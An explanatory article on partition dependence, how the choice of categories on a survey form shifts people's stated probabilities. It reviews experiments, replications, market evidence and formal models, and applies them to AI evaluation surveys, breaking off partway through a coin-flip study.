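# Partition dependence when eliciting human judgments for AI evaluation

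## What partition dependence is and where it can enter an AI evaluation

Partition dependence is the tendency of a reported judgment about an event to change with how the possible outcomes are divided into categories. Psychologists and decision analysts have studied it mainly in probability judgments. It matters for AI evaluation because much of what is known about the abilities and dangers of AI systems depends on people's answers to set questions. For instance, experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and paid annotators mark texts as harmful or harmless. In each case someone chose the categories beforehand, and different ones might have produced different numbers.

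Suppose a forecaster must predict how an AI system will score next year on a new benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks, here marked out of 100). The form offers three ranges: "below 50", "50 to 75" and "above 75". The forecaster knows nothing about the benchmark and gives each range the same probability, so "above 75" gets about 33%. If the form's author splits the top range into "75 to 90" and "above 90", each of the four ranges gets 25%, and the probability of a score above 75 rises to 50%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. Splitting the bottom range has the opposite effect. If "below 50" is split into five ten-point ranges and the top range is left whole, "above 75" is one of seven ranges and gets about 14%.

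Most forecasters know something about the subject, and few answer with exactly equal shares. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that a typical person starts from equal shares and adjusts too little for what they know. In their studies, the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, though top experts in decision analysis still showed it. If this explanation is right, a forecaster who privately gives the top range a 10% chance would report between 10% and 33% on the three-range form and between 10% and 50% on the four-range form.

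The forecaster's form is an elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting a person to state a judgment. Its ranges make up a partition, a division of the possible outcomes into non-overlapping categories that together cover all of them. The equal share, 1/K for each of K categories, is the ignorance prior, the probability someone would give each category if they knew nothing to tell them apart. The private 10% is a latent belief, the probability a person would report if the categories did not influence the answer. Researchers cannot observe a latent belief directly, so they infer it, usually by comparing answers under different partitions and assuming some model of the distortion.

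### The rule that the answers break

Probabilities have to add up. If an event consists of several parts that do not overlap, its probability must equal the sum of theirs:

P(above 75) = P(75 to 90) + P(above 90)

This equation does not include the outcomes outside the event, so the event's probability must also stay the same however one divides those outcomes. The forecaster breaks the rule both ways, moving the probability from 1/3 to 2/4 when the top range is split and from 1/3 to 1/7 when the bottom range is split.

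However, the answers on each form look fine by themselves, because three thirds sum to one, as do four quarters and seven sevenths. Many surveys reject answers that do not sum to 100%, but that check will never catch partition dependence, because the contradiction is between two forms and a respondent normally sees only one.

A related pattern, subadditivity, can appear within one person's answers when they give an event less probability as a whole than they give its parts in total. Unpacking a category means replacing it with several narrower ones that cover the same outcomes. Both ideas come from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, whose *Support Theory* (1994) treats judged probability as attaching to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Unpacking the event in question tends to raise its judged probability, and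 unpacking the alternatives tends to lower it. There are exceptions. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) discusses a finding by Sloman and colleagues that people judged death from disease less likely when it was unpacked into pneumonia (an unlikely cause) and all other diseases.

Subadditivity and partition dependence overlap, but they may have different causes. A person who reads "cirrhosis" in a list of diseases may not have thought of it until then, and it is reasonable to raise an estimate after remembering something relevant. Splitting "above 75" at 90 adds a category without reminding anyone of a new possibility. Fox and Clemen argue that such reminders cannot fully explain their results.

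A sum above one is also weak evidence of what caused it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the model Jev judged separately whether each of three mutually exclusive labels applied to an item. Its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average and exceeded one on 159 of 160 items. This looks like human subadditivity, but the paper traces the excess to a general tendency to endorse any statement that names a single label. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave probabilities that summed to only 0.71 on average.

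### Why equal shares are no defence

The forecaster could reply that equal shares were the only honest answer. This is an old argument in probability theory, which John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921. Under this principle, someone with no reason to favour any outcome over another should consider them all equally likely. Hardly anyone objects to applying it to a die, where it gives each face a probability of 1/6.

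Keynes also saw the difficulty. In his example, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. Under the principle of indifference, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3, but it rises to 1/2 if Ireland and Great Britain are merged into "the British Isles". The benchmark form has the same problem, with score ranges in place of countries.

In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), the philosopher of science John Norton finds it far-fetched to escape the paradox by saying that only one of the partitions is the right one to be indifferent over. Even if some feature singled out one partition, a person could be unaware of it, and the paradox would return. Norton also gives a case in which no such feature can exist. A glass holds a mixture of water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine lies somewhere between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water must then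 lie in the same range, so the two descriptions match perfectly and any reason to favour one applies equally to the other.

The same case arises with AI agents. Suppose a respondent knows only that an agent will need between half an hour and two hours per task. If the respondent divides the time into three equal ranges (0.5 to 1 hour, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2) and treats them as equally likely, the chance that the agent needs less than an hour is 1/3. But the same agent completes between half a task and two tasks per hour. If the respondent divides that speed into three equal ranges instead, the chance that the agent completes more than one task per hour, which is the same event, is 2/3.

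Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone in that state has the same attitude to "above 75", "above 90" and "below 75", and probabilities that have to add up cannot express that. Equal probabilities are appropriate only for someone who knows enough to identify the right partition, and the forecaster did not know that much about the new benchmark. Some statisticians recommend choosing the level of detail by scientific judgment, which is roughly what a careful survey designer does. The published figure then depends on the designer's judgment, even though it is presented as the respondent's.

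A respondent may assume that whoever wrote the form knew the subject and drew the ranges where scores were likely to fall, in which case it is sensible to treat the categories as evidence. But a researcher who wanted an independent opinion then gets back some of the form writer's assumptions, and cannot tell how much they influenced the answer.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports partition dependence even when people give lower and upper probabilities instead of a single number. A range does let people express ignorance under any partition, by answering "anywhere from 0 to 1", and a majority did so in an earlier study. Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999), in *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, asked people for the lowest and highest probability of drawing a red marble from a bag of unknown colours, and 59 of 99 gave exactly 0 and 1.

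### Four places where categories enter

Categories enter an AI evaluation through the events whose probabilities people estimate, the response scale, the labels annotators choose from, and the items people divide priority among. The classic theory is about the probabilities of events, and extending it to each of the other three requires a different argument.

The theory of partition dependence closely fits judgments about events. When a respondent divides 100% among five levels of harm from an AI accident, for example, the levels are mutually exclusive, cover every possibility and share a fixed total, as the theory requires. The theory also applies to a question about a single event, because the wording can suggest a partition even if the question doesn't list one. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) compares two questions about next week's weather.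 People tend to think of two outcomes, with an ignorance prior of 1/2, when asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day, but of seven outcomes, with a prior of 1/7, when asked how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday. By analogy, an expert could give different answers to "Will this company have the top-ranked model next year?" and "Will the top-ranked model next year be this company's?"

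The response scale is the set of answers a person may give, such as percentages, "1 in X" or a list of ranges. Sometimes the ranges are themselves the events being judged. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) randomly assigned about 1,300 Americans to 13 versions of a scale on which people spread probability over ranges of future inflation. With the standard ten ranges, respondents put 13% on inflation between −2% and 2%. When the researchers divided that interval into more ranges, for 14 in all, respondents put 20% on it, although the full scale covered the same span. The same change produced nearly the same proportional increase in a survey of more than 4,000 German households. The theory applies directly to this design, so it should also apply to any AI survey that asks for probabilities over ranges of dates or scores.

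Partition dependence does not apply directly when a respondent picks one answer from a list such as "less than 1%", "1 to 10%" and "more than 10%". The list divides the range of possible answers rather than the event being judged, and the respondent picks one option instead of dividing a total among them. The list may still influence people, for instance if they assume the middle option is the typical answer, but that is a different mechanism and needs separate evidence.

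The grouping of labels might also influence annotators who must pick exactly one label even when several seem right. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein note that a single choice cannot be divided equally among options, but they find that grouping still affects it. In their first experiment, people were 36 percentage points more likely to choose from a category when the menu listed its items separately than when it combined them into one entry. Their later experiments suggest that people read the grouping as a hint about what others usually choose. An annotator who sees four kinds of harassment and a single catch-all category, "other", might likewise conclude that harassment is common in the material. This is an inference, because the menus in the first experiment held charities, films, books and magazines rather than harm labels. There is direct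 evidence that the labelling instrument matters. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports that the share of the same tweets that people marked as offensive varied across five versions of the instrument with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, though that variation may not come from the categories.

When a panel divides 100 points or a budget among priorities, the total is fixed, so the way the options are listed can affect how much each receives. Tannenbaum and colleagues illustrate this with a savings plan. An employee who splits money equally among domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds puts two thirds in stocks. If the plan instead listed one stock option and two bond options, the same habit would put one third in stocks. Similarly, a panel dividing points among AI risks could give misuse more points in total when its subtypes are listed separately than when "misuse"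 is a single item. Probabilities must add up, but the importance of a broad risk need not equal the summed importance of its parts, especially where the parts overlap. If the points move when the list changes, the list affected the allocation, but there is no standard for deciding which allocation was mistaken.

### Anchoring, order and wording

Other effects can change survey answers even when the partition stays the same. If respondents read that a famous researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and then give higher estimates, they are anchoring on that number. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) uses a model with one term for partition dependence and separate terms for anchoring on earlier answers. If people worry more about AI when questions about its dangers come before questions about its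 medical uses, that is an order effect. If one respondent takes "catastrophe" to mean a thousand deaths and another takes it to mean a million, the wording is ambiguous and they are estimating the probabilities of different events.

In practice these effects can occur together. Becker and colleagues also moved the whole inflation scale up or down, keeping ten ranges of the same relative widths, and the average forecast went from −0.32% on the lowest scale to 8.15% on the highest. Spreading probability equally over the new ranges would produce such a shift, but so would anchoring on the middle of the scale. Their test that divided the central ranges more finely is easier to interpret, because the ends and the middle of the scale stayed fixed. Shifting the scale did not significantly change the single best guess that respondents gave afterwards, which suggests that it affected the forecasts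 they reported more than their beliefs. However, with only about 100 people per version, a small change could have gone undetected.

Wording causes a similar difficulty with lists of harms. If "catastrophe" is replaced with three levels defined by death toll, the new list has more categories and a clearer meaning, so a higher total across the three levels could come from either change.

Researchers can separate these explanations with a split-ballot test, which randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question. For the benchmark, every respondent would see "above 75" worded the same way and placed at the end of the list. Half would see two ranges below it and half would see six. If the second group gave "above 75" less probability, neither a new reading of the phrase nor a reminder about high scores could explain the difference. Anchoring still could, because the longer list shows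 respondents the numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. Categories without numbers therefore make a cleaner test.

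## The experiments that established the effect, and their replication

The earliest evidence comes from research on fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to show how a system can fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people using such a tree would notice if something had been left out. Their tree of reasons why a car might not start had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and a catch-all labelled "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

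Students who saw the whole tree put about 8% of cases in the catch-all category. A second group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and vandalism branches, to which the first group had given a total of 39%. Since the catch-all category now covered those causes too, it should have received about 47%, but it received 14%. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and other-engine branches, and gave the catch-all category 23% when it should have received 61%. Most of the missing probability went to the remaining branches. In the second group, the battery branch received 43%, up from 26% in the first.

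The researchers repeated the test with experienced mechanics, who presumably knew that ignition systems fail whether or not a diagram mentions them. The mechanics' catch-all category grew by only about half as much as it should have, which is a large error but smaller than the students'. The students' catch-all category grew by 16% of the required amount in one group and 28% in the other.

These results do not show that the number of categories caused the error. A student who sees no ignition branch may not think of the ignition, or may assume that the tree lists every cause that matters. The label "all other problems" is also vague. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the same underestimation of the catch-all category and designed an experiment to separate these three explanations. In the 1978 paper, when the researchers presented one branch as two, people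 gave the two parts more in total than they had given the single branch. This result fits the category explanation better, but two labels may also bring more causes to mind than one.

### Two wordings of the same question

Fox and Rottenstreich avoided this difficulty in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) by changing the partition without listing any categories, as in the two questions about next Sunday's weather. The yes-or-no wording, "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?", has an ignorance prior of 1/2. The which-one wording, "Will the hottest day be Sunday?", has a prior of 1/7. Both questions mention Sunday and ask about the same event, so neither reminds people of a possibility that the other leaves out.

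The original paper is short and leaves out many details, so Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, reconstructed its designs and figures before repeating most of the work. In the first study, 94 people answered questions about the hottest day of the week, the winner of a women's lacrosse league, and which of the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones share index would rise most. With the which-one wording, 49% of answers equalled one divided by the number of days, teams or companies, compared with 19% with the yes-or-no wording. Answers of one half were more common with the yes-or-no wording (19%) than with the which-one wording (8%).

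A second study, with 42 people, tested whether the which-one wording makes any event sound less likely, whatever partition it suggests. It asked for the probability that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Here the yes-or-no wording suggests weekday or weekend, and so 1/2, while the which-one wording suggests five days out of seven, or 71%. If partitions matter, the which-one wording should now produce higher answers. It did on average (72% against 61%), but the medians were almost the same (71% and 69%), so the difference in averages came from some respondents and not the typical one.

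In both studies people had little to go on. In another, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant called K.T., described as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. They also learned that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants. The median probability that K.T. would get an offer was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a comparison with the other applicants. Relevant information therefore did not remove the effect. (One more study asked students to estimate where their own scores would fall within a group, but the paper says so little about its method that Ding and Feldman left it out of their replication.)

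In the last study, people made a choice instead of giving a number. Each of 144 people could take $10 for certain or a bet that paid $50 if General Motors rose more than any other share in the index that day, and the researchers paid some of them, picked at random, according to their choices. Of those given the yes-or-no wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% of those given the which-one wording. This was the weakest result of the set. The difference was between roughly 17 people and 8, and it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

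### The registered replication

Ding and Feldman published the final version of their replication in *Royal Society Open Science* in July 2025. It is a Registered Report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which ran the review, confirms that no data existed at that point. Having the plan accepted first protects the result from a common problem in older psychology, where researchers could try several analyses and publish the one that worked.

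The sample was 603 American adults recruited online, more than four times as many as in any of the original studies. Ding and Feldman randomly assigned 300 of them to yes-or-no wordings and 303 to which-one wordings, and everyone answered the questions from all four studies in random order. The researchers had to change a few details, replacing General Motors, which had left the index, with IBM and telling respondents that the lacrosse league had seven teams.

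The table gives the median answers for the five probability questions. Its last two columns show the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The 2003 figure for the first three questions is a single estimate covering all three.

| Question | Equal share, yes-or-no and which-one | Median answer, yes-or-no and which-one | Effect in 2003 | Effect in 2025 |
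|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% and 14% | 23.75% and 15% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% and 14% | 20% and 15% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| IBM rises most in the index | 50% and 3% | 10% and 5% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 60% and 71% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% and 10% | 70% and 50% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The weekday question provides the most convincing evidence, because the predicted effect is in the opposite direction there and the answers shifted in that direction. Only the job offer question had an effect about as large as the original. Ding and Feldman had expected the other effects to shrink, since small studies that reach publication tend to overestimate effects. The samples also differed, as the original participants were university students and the new ones came from the general public.

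The effects look more modest compared with how far the equal share moved. For the hottest day, changing the wording moved the equal share by 36 percentage points and the average answer by 5, from 27% to 32%. For K.T., the equal share moved by 40 points and the average answer by 12. Relative to the equal share's movement, the effect was largest for the weekday question, where the average answer moved by 10 points and the equal share by 21, and smallest for the IBM question, where they moved by 2 and 47 points.

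One reason for the small shifts is that wording only partly determines which partition people use. Among people who saw the yes-or-no wording of the Sunday question, 34% still gave an answer within five points of 1/7, and only 19% gave one close to 1/2. Many respondents evidently counted the seven days of the week despite the wording. People have less room to substitute their own partition when a form prints its categories.

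The IBM question did not replicate the effect on any test in the main analysis. About 41% of people in each group gave an answer of 8% or less, so the wording made no difference to how many came close to 1/30. Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgments may work differently. Respondents may also have seen too many similar questions by then. Among those who answered the IBM question first, the averages were 22% and 14%, a difference that passed the strict threshold on one of two tests. Among everyone else there was practically no difference. Ding and Feldman conclude that any influence of order was probably very small, and this comparison involves a minority of the sample, so it is only a lead for another experiment. The main result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, because the study was designed to detect effects of about 0.27 or more, and the data on this question are compatible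 with anything from slightly below zero to 0.24.

The choice between payments showed no effect either. The bet attracted 21.0% of people with the yes-or-no wording and 23.8% with the which-one wording, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. However, the new respondents received a fixed fee whatever they chose, whereas some respondents in 2003 could win the money. The bet could also miss a change in people's estimates. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should take it if IBM's chance is above 20%, and the median estimates were 10% and 5%, so a shift between them would not change the choice. The result is still a reason to doubt whether partitions affect decisions as well as stated probabilities, and the original evidence for an effect on decisions was weak.

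Ding and Feldman also asked everyone for the probability that each event would not happen. The two answers generally added up to 100%, except for the IBM question in its which-one wording. Yet the "will not happen" answers depended on the wording in much the same way, with medians of 72% and 85% for Sunday and 30% and 50% for K.T. So people's two answers can add up to 100% even when both depend on the wording.

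Under the registered plan, the replication would count as successful if at least three of the four studies had results in the same direction as the originals. Three did, and Ding and Feldman call the result mostly successful. But the plan did not say how to count a study in which only two of three questions showed the effect, and they decided after seeing the data that two was enough. One of those two was the lacrosse question, where the groups differed on a test comparing the ranks of answers but not on one comparing averages. Had they counted that question as a failure, only two studies would have succeeded, which the plan called "mixed". The replication atlas run by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists this as the only replication of *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* and codes it as mixed. Both labels are defensible. The effect on stated probabilities is real for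 some questions, smaller than the 2003 paper suggested, and absent or too small to detect for at least one.

### Printed categories and people who know the subject

Most forms used in AI evaluation print their categories, so the five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* are a closer model for them than experiments that change the wording of a question. The first two studies established the effect for discrete events, such as which of several candidates wins, and for continuous quantities that the researcher has divided into ranges. Studies 3 and 4 found that the bias weakens with knowledge of the subject, and Study 5 found the bias in leading experts on decision analysis, the field that advises organisations on how to elicit probabilities.

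Fox and Clemen also returned to the fault tree. They argue that the explanations offered for the 1978 result, including forgotten causes and vague labels, cannot fully account for their own findings. They say the same of demand effects, in which participants guess what the researcher wants and supply it. If they are right, the mechanics' error was partly a case of partition dependence, although the 1978 experiment does not separate that explanation from the others.

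The decision analysts were experts in eliciting probabilities, so their results show that knowing about judgment biases in general does not make a person immune. They don't show whether knowing a great deal about the events themselves would. Better evidence on that question comes from Studies 3 and 4, the results from the mechanics, and a later experiment with incomplete fault trees described in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*. In that experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not move enough probability into the catch-all category. These results all indicate that knowledge reduces the error, but not how much knowledge it would take to remove it. Researchers cannot randomly assign years of experience, so the comparisons between experts and others could also reflect other differences between the groups.

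The laboratory experiments in *Between Ignorance and Truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006) controlled what people had the chance to learn. Participants saw sequences of objects, such as coloured shapes, in which some features appeared more often than others, and then judged how likely each feature was. Suppose 40% of the objects are black and 40% are triangles, and the objects come in two colours but four shapes. Someone who had learned the frequencies would give 40% for both. Someone pulled towards equal shares would give more than 40% for black, because an equal share among two colours is 50%, and less than 40% for triangles, because an equal share among four shapes is 25%.

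People's estimates fell between the frequency they had seen and the equal share, even though they had watched the objects go by minutes earlier. The bias was smaller among people who were more confident in what they had learned, but confidence made no difference when the number of categories was especially prominent. The categories had to be prominent when the researchers asked for the probabilities, but it did not matter whether they were prominent while people were learning. This is the most useful detail in the paper for a survey designer, because it suggests that at least part of the bias comes from the form, which the designer can change.

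### Markets with money at stake

People may lean on equal shares because a survey gives them no reason to think harder, whereas a prediction market rewards accuracy with money. Traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, so a claim that pays $10 and trades at $6.50 implies a probability of 65%. A trader who spots an inflated price can profit by selling, and many economists would expect such trades to correct the bias. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, tested whether they do, using two experiments and two sets of records from real markets.

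In the laboratory experiment, 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The researchers divided the possible values of each outcome into four ranges, then merged either the two lowest or the two highest for each trading group. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, gives the example of temperatures in Münster, Germany. When the two highest ranges were separate, the claim on 20 to 23.9 degrees traded at 0.354 and the claim on 24 degrees or more at 0.496, a total of 0.85. When they were merged into a single claim, "above 20 degrees", it traded at 0.707.

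Across all outcomes, the two split ranges together cost more than the merged range, by 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather. Each group traded three claims, so a trader who knew nothing would value the merged range at 1/3 and the two split ranges at 2/3 together, a difference of 0.333. The gaps were all smaller than this, which is consistent with traders who knew something about the outcomes but adjusted too little for it. Because the prices of separate claims need not add up to one, traders may also have overpaid for narrow ranges in general, in which case the gaps would reflect both that overpayment and partition dependence.

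The second experiment ran for several weeks with 456 people, who traded on how many games basketball teams would win in the 2006 NBA playoffs and how many goals football teams would score in that year's World Cup. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes how one group could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 games or 8 to 11 games, while the other could bet on 4 to 11. Participants also stated probabilities for the ranges. Those for the split ranges added up to more than the probability of the merged range, by a median of 0.20 in basketball and 0.15 in football. The effect persisted even though participants had time to follow the teams and learn from other people's trades.

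The two sets of market records are also consistent with partition dependence, but they are weaker evidence because nobody randomly assigned the partitions. One covers 153 markets run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, in which professionals traded on economic statistics. The prices predicted the statistics adequately but were biased towards equal probabilities for all the ranges on offer. The other covers 6.3 million starts in horse races between 1992 and 2001. Bettors overvalued long shots more in races with fewer horses, as partition dependence predicts, because an equal share of the probability is 20% in a race of five horses and 9% in a race of eleven. However, races with fewer horses may differ from others in ways that also affect betting. Sonnemann and colleagues reply that another explanation might fit any one of their four studies, but that none fits all four.

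Financial incentives therefore do not reliably eliminate the bias. They may still reduce it, but these experiments did not test this because they did not compare paid with unpaid respondents. They also ran the two versions of each market in separate groups, so no trader could buy the merged claim in one group and sell its parts in the other. An exchange that offered both versions at once would probably close much of the price gap.

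### What a survey designer can assume

The direction of the effect is fairly predictable, but its size is not. Changing the wording moved average answers by 2 to 12 percentage points in the replication. Splitting one end of a printed scale while merging the other produced gaps of 15 to 27 points in the laboratory markets, and dividing the central range more finely produced a 7-point difference in the inflation survey by Becker and colleagues. Removing whole branches from the fault tree left the students' estimates for the catch-all category 33 to 38 points too low, though forgotten causes probably account for some of that.

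Subtracting an average of these figures from the results of an AI survey would not be a valid correction, because the figures come from different tasks and the equal share changed by a different amount in each. Most of the events were also fairly likely, whereas AI surveys often ask about outcomes that respondents consider very unlikely. For those outcomes, a shift of two percentage points could raise an answer from 1% to 3%. The racetrack records on long shots suggest that small probabilities are subject to the same bias, but those records are observational, and none of these experiments asked about AI.

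A designer can expect experts to be less prone to partition dependence than the public on subjects they know well, but not immune to it. The size of their advantage probably depends on what they have been able to observe. A mechanic sees hundreds of cars that will not start and finds out each time what was wrong. An AI researcher may have comparable experience of benchmark scores or training failures, but has never seen an AI catastrophe on the scale that risk surveys describe, and so cannot have learned from experience how often each kind occurs. On questions about such catastrophes, the researcher may be more like someone guessing next Sunday's weather than like the mechanic. This is an inference from the laboratory results, and testing it would require a split-ballot study that gave AI experts different partitions of the same risk.

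## Models of the pull towards equal shares

The experiments show which way an answer moves when the categories change, but predicting how far it will move on a new form requires a formula. Psychologists and economists have proposed several, which mostly predict the same direction but can differ widely on the size.

### Support theory

The oldest comes from Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory*. Each description of an event, A, has a support, written s(A), which is a positive number for how strong a person finds the evidence for A. Support may rest on hard data, such as a homicide rate, or on an impression, such as how closely a student fits the stereotype of an engineer, as Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, explain. If a form lists K categories, A₁ to A_K, the judged probability of category i is its share of the total support:

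P(Aᵢ) = s(Aᵢ) / [s(A₁) + s(A₂) + … + s(A_K)]

A yes/no question is the case with two categories, A and "not A".

Nothing in this formula pulls answers towards 1/K. The list matters because of a further assumption, that a broad description gets no more support than its parts get in total. Let H be "homicide", Hₐ "homicide by an acquaintance" and Hₛ "homicide by a stranger". Then:

s(H) ≤ s(Hₐ or Hₛ) ≤ s(Hₐ) + s(Hₛ)

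The middle term is one category whose label spells out both parts. Suppose an investigator is working out how a company's secret files leaked, and finds support of 2 for "hackers" and 3 for "any other cause". Hackers get 2/5, or 40%. If the form replaces "any other cause" with "staff error" and "a supplier's mistake", and each has a support of 2, hackers get 2/6, or 33%, even though the evidence about them has not changed.

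Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 115 Stanford students and staff. They described college students who each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, named one course each had taken, and asked for the probability of each major in a separate question. For 108 of the 115 people, the probabilities summed to more than 100%. According to the theory, this happens because someone judging "economics" against "not economics" underweights the evidence for the other three majors, and does the same when judging each of the others.

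The theory does not specify how much support a broad description loses, so it cannot give a numerical prediction for a new form until someone has measured the support for every description on that form. The next two models need only the latent belief and one other number.

### The linear mixture

The simplest way to write down a pull towards equal shares is as a weighted average:

r = (1 − w) × p + w/K

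Here r is the reported probability, p is the latent belief, K is the number of categories and w is the weight on the equal share, between 0 and 1. Clemen and Ulu proposed a model of this kind in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008). Their model combines the support for an event with a term for a prior belief that all categories are equally likely, and they report experimental evidence supporting the model.

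Rearranging the formula gives the error, r − p = w × (1/K − p). The model therefore predicts that people overstate the probability of events they consider less likely than the equal share, 1/K, and understate the probability of events they consider more likely. They report a latent belief of exactly 1/K without error.

If w is the same on two forms that leave the event whole, the two reports differ by w times the difference between the equal shares, so published results can give estimates of w. The averages in Ding and Feldman's replication imply a w of about 0.14 for the hottest day, 0.30 for the job offer, 0.48 for the weekday question and 0.04 for the IBM question. These estimates are probably too low, since many respondents ignored the partition that the wording suggested. The price gaps in the laboratory markets imply 0.45 to 0.80, which may be too high because traders may have overpaid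 for narrow ranges in general. Even allowing for both problems, w seems to vary with the question and the setting.

The formula may not describe any individual either. If 30% of respondents write 1/K and the other 70% report their latent beliefs, the group average follows the formula exactly with w = 0.3, although no respondent has mixed the two. This is realistic, because nearly half of the which-one answers in the first of the 2003 studies were exactly 1/K. Researchers can check for it by looking for a spike at 1/K in the distribution of answers.

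### The entropy model

Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, treats a report as a compromise between accuracy and a wish to remain noncommittal. The person chooses the set of reports, r, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × D(r‖p) − (1 − λ) × H(r)

D(r‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum over all categories of rᵢ × ln(rᵢ/pᵢ), and it is zero when the reports equal the latent beliefs. H(r) is the entropy of the reports, minus the sum of rᵢ × ln(rᵢ), which is largest when all the shares are equal. The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two. Solving the problem gives a short formula:

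rᵢ = pᵢ^λ / (p₁^λ + p₂^λ + … + p_K^λ)

With λ = 1 people report what they believe, and with λ = 0 they give every category 1/K. Values between 0 and 1 pull the answers towards equal shares, and values above 1 make them more extreme than people's beliefs. Support theory gives this formula when the support for each event is p^λ. If λ is 1 or less, the support for an event is never more than the total support for its parts.

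Suleymanov also shows that preferring high entropy is mathematically the same as preferring to stay close to equal shares. The entropy model and the linear mixture therefore both average p with equal shares. The mixture takes a weighted arithmetic mean of p and 1/K, while the entropy model takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales the result to sum to one.

The mixture and entropy models differ in how splitting other categories affects the ratio between two reported probabilities. Suppose the latent beliefs are 10% and 20%, and w is 0.3. The mixture model gives reports of 13% and 20% on a five-category form. If the form's author splits the other categories to make ten in total, the reports become 10% and 17%, so the ratio falls from 0.65 to 0.59. In the entropy model with a fixed λ, the ratio stays the same. The same holds in support theory generally, so a ratio that changes with the number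 of categories counts against both support theory and the fixed-λ entropy model.

### A belief of 10% on different forms

Suppose an expert privately gives an accident a 10% chance and considers the other categories equally likely. The table shows what the expert would report under the linear mixture with w = 0.3 and under the entropy model with λ = 0.5.

| Form | Equal share | Linear mixture | Entropy model |
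|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | 50% | 22% | 25% |
| Five categories | 20% | 13% | 14% |
| The same five, with the accident split into two equally likely parts | 33% (both parts) | 17% | 19% |
| Ten categories, accident left whole | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Twenty categories, accident left whole | 5% | 8.5% | 7% |

For the yes/no question, the mixture gives 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. The entropy model with λ = 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, so 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 3, or 25%. On the five-category form, each of the other four categories has a latent belief of 22.5%, which is 2.25 times the accident's 10%. The square root of 2.25 is 1.5, so the accident gets 1/(1 + 4 × 1.5), or about 14%.

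A yes/no question can therefore inflate the reported probability of a rare event more than a longer list does, even if the designer chose it to avoid suggesting categories. A longer list lowers the reported probability only if the extra categories divide the alternatives. If they divide the accident, the reported probability rises, as the third row shows. The comparison also assumes that w and λ are the same across question forms.

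The instruction to make answers add up to 100% matters for the same reason. Suleymanov suggests that people who do not get this instruction judge each category as a separate yes/no question. On the five-category form, the mixture would then give the accident 22% again, and the five answers would sum to 145%.

The models' predictions differ for very unlikely events. If the latent belief is 0.1%, a yes/no question gives 3% in the entropy model and 15% in the mixture, because the mixture can never produce an answer below w/K. That minimum is hard to reconcile with some responses in the replication, where about 41% of the people who saw the yes/no wording of the IBM question answered 8% or less. Under the mixture model, anyone with a w of 0.3 who was thinking of two outcomes would have said at least 15%, so those respondents either had a much smaller w or were thinking of all thirty companies.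 The choice of model matters more for questions about catastrophes, where latent beliefs may be well under 1%, than for most of the events in the laboratory studies.

### The coin-flip test

Asking about something whose true probability is known helps show how well a formula recovers a latent belief. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) asked people how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin and offered incentives for their answers. One experiment had 104 food court customers in Pittsburgh and the other had 308 students at Berkeley. The researchers asked about the same ten tosses on several forms, ranging from eleven categories (one for each possible number of heads) to yes/no questions about a single number.

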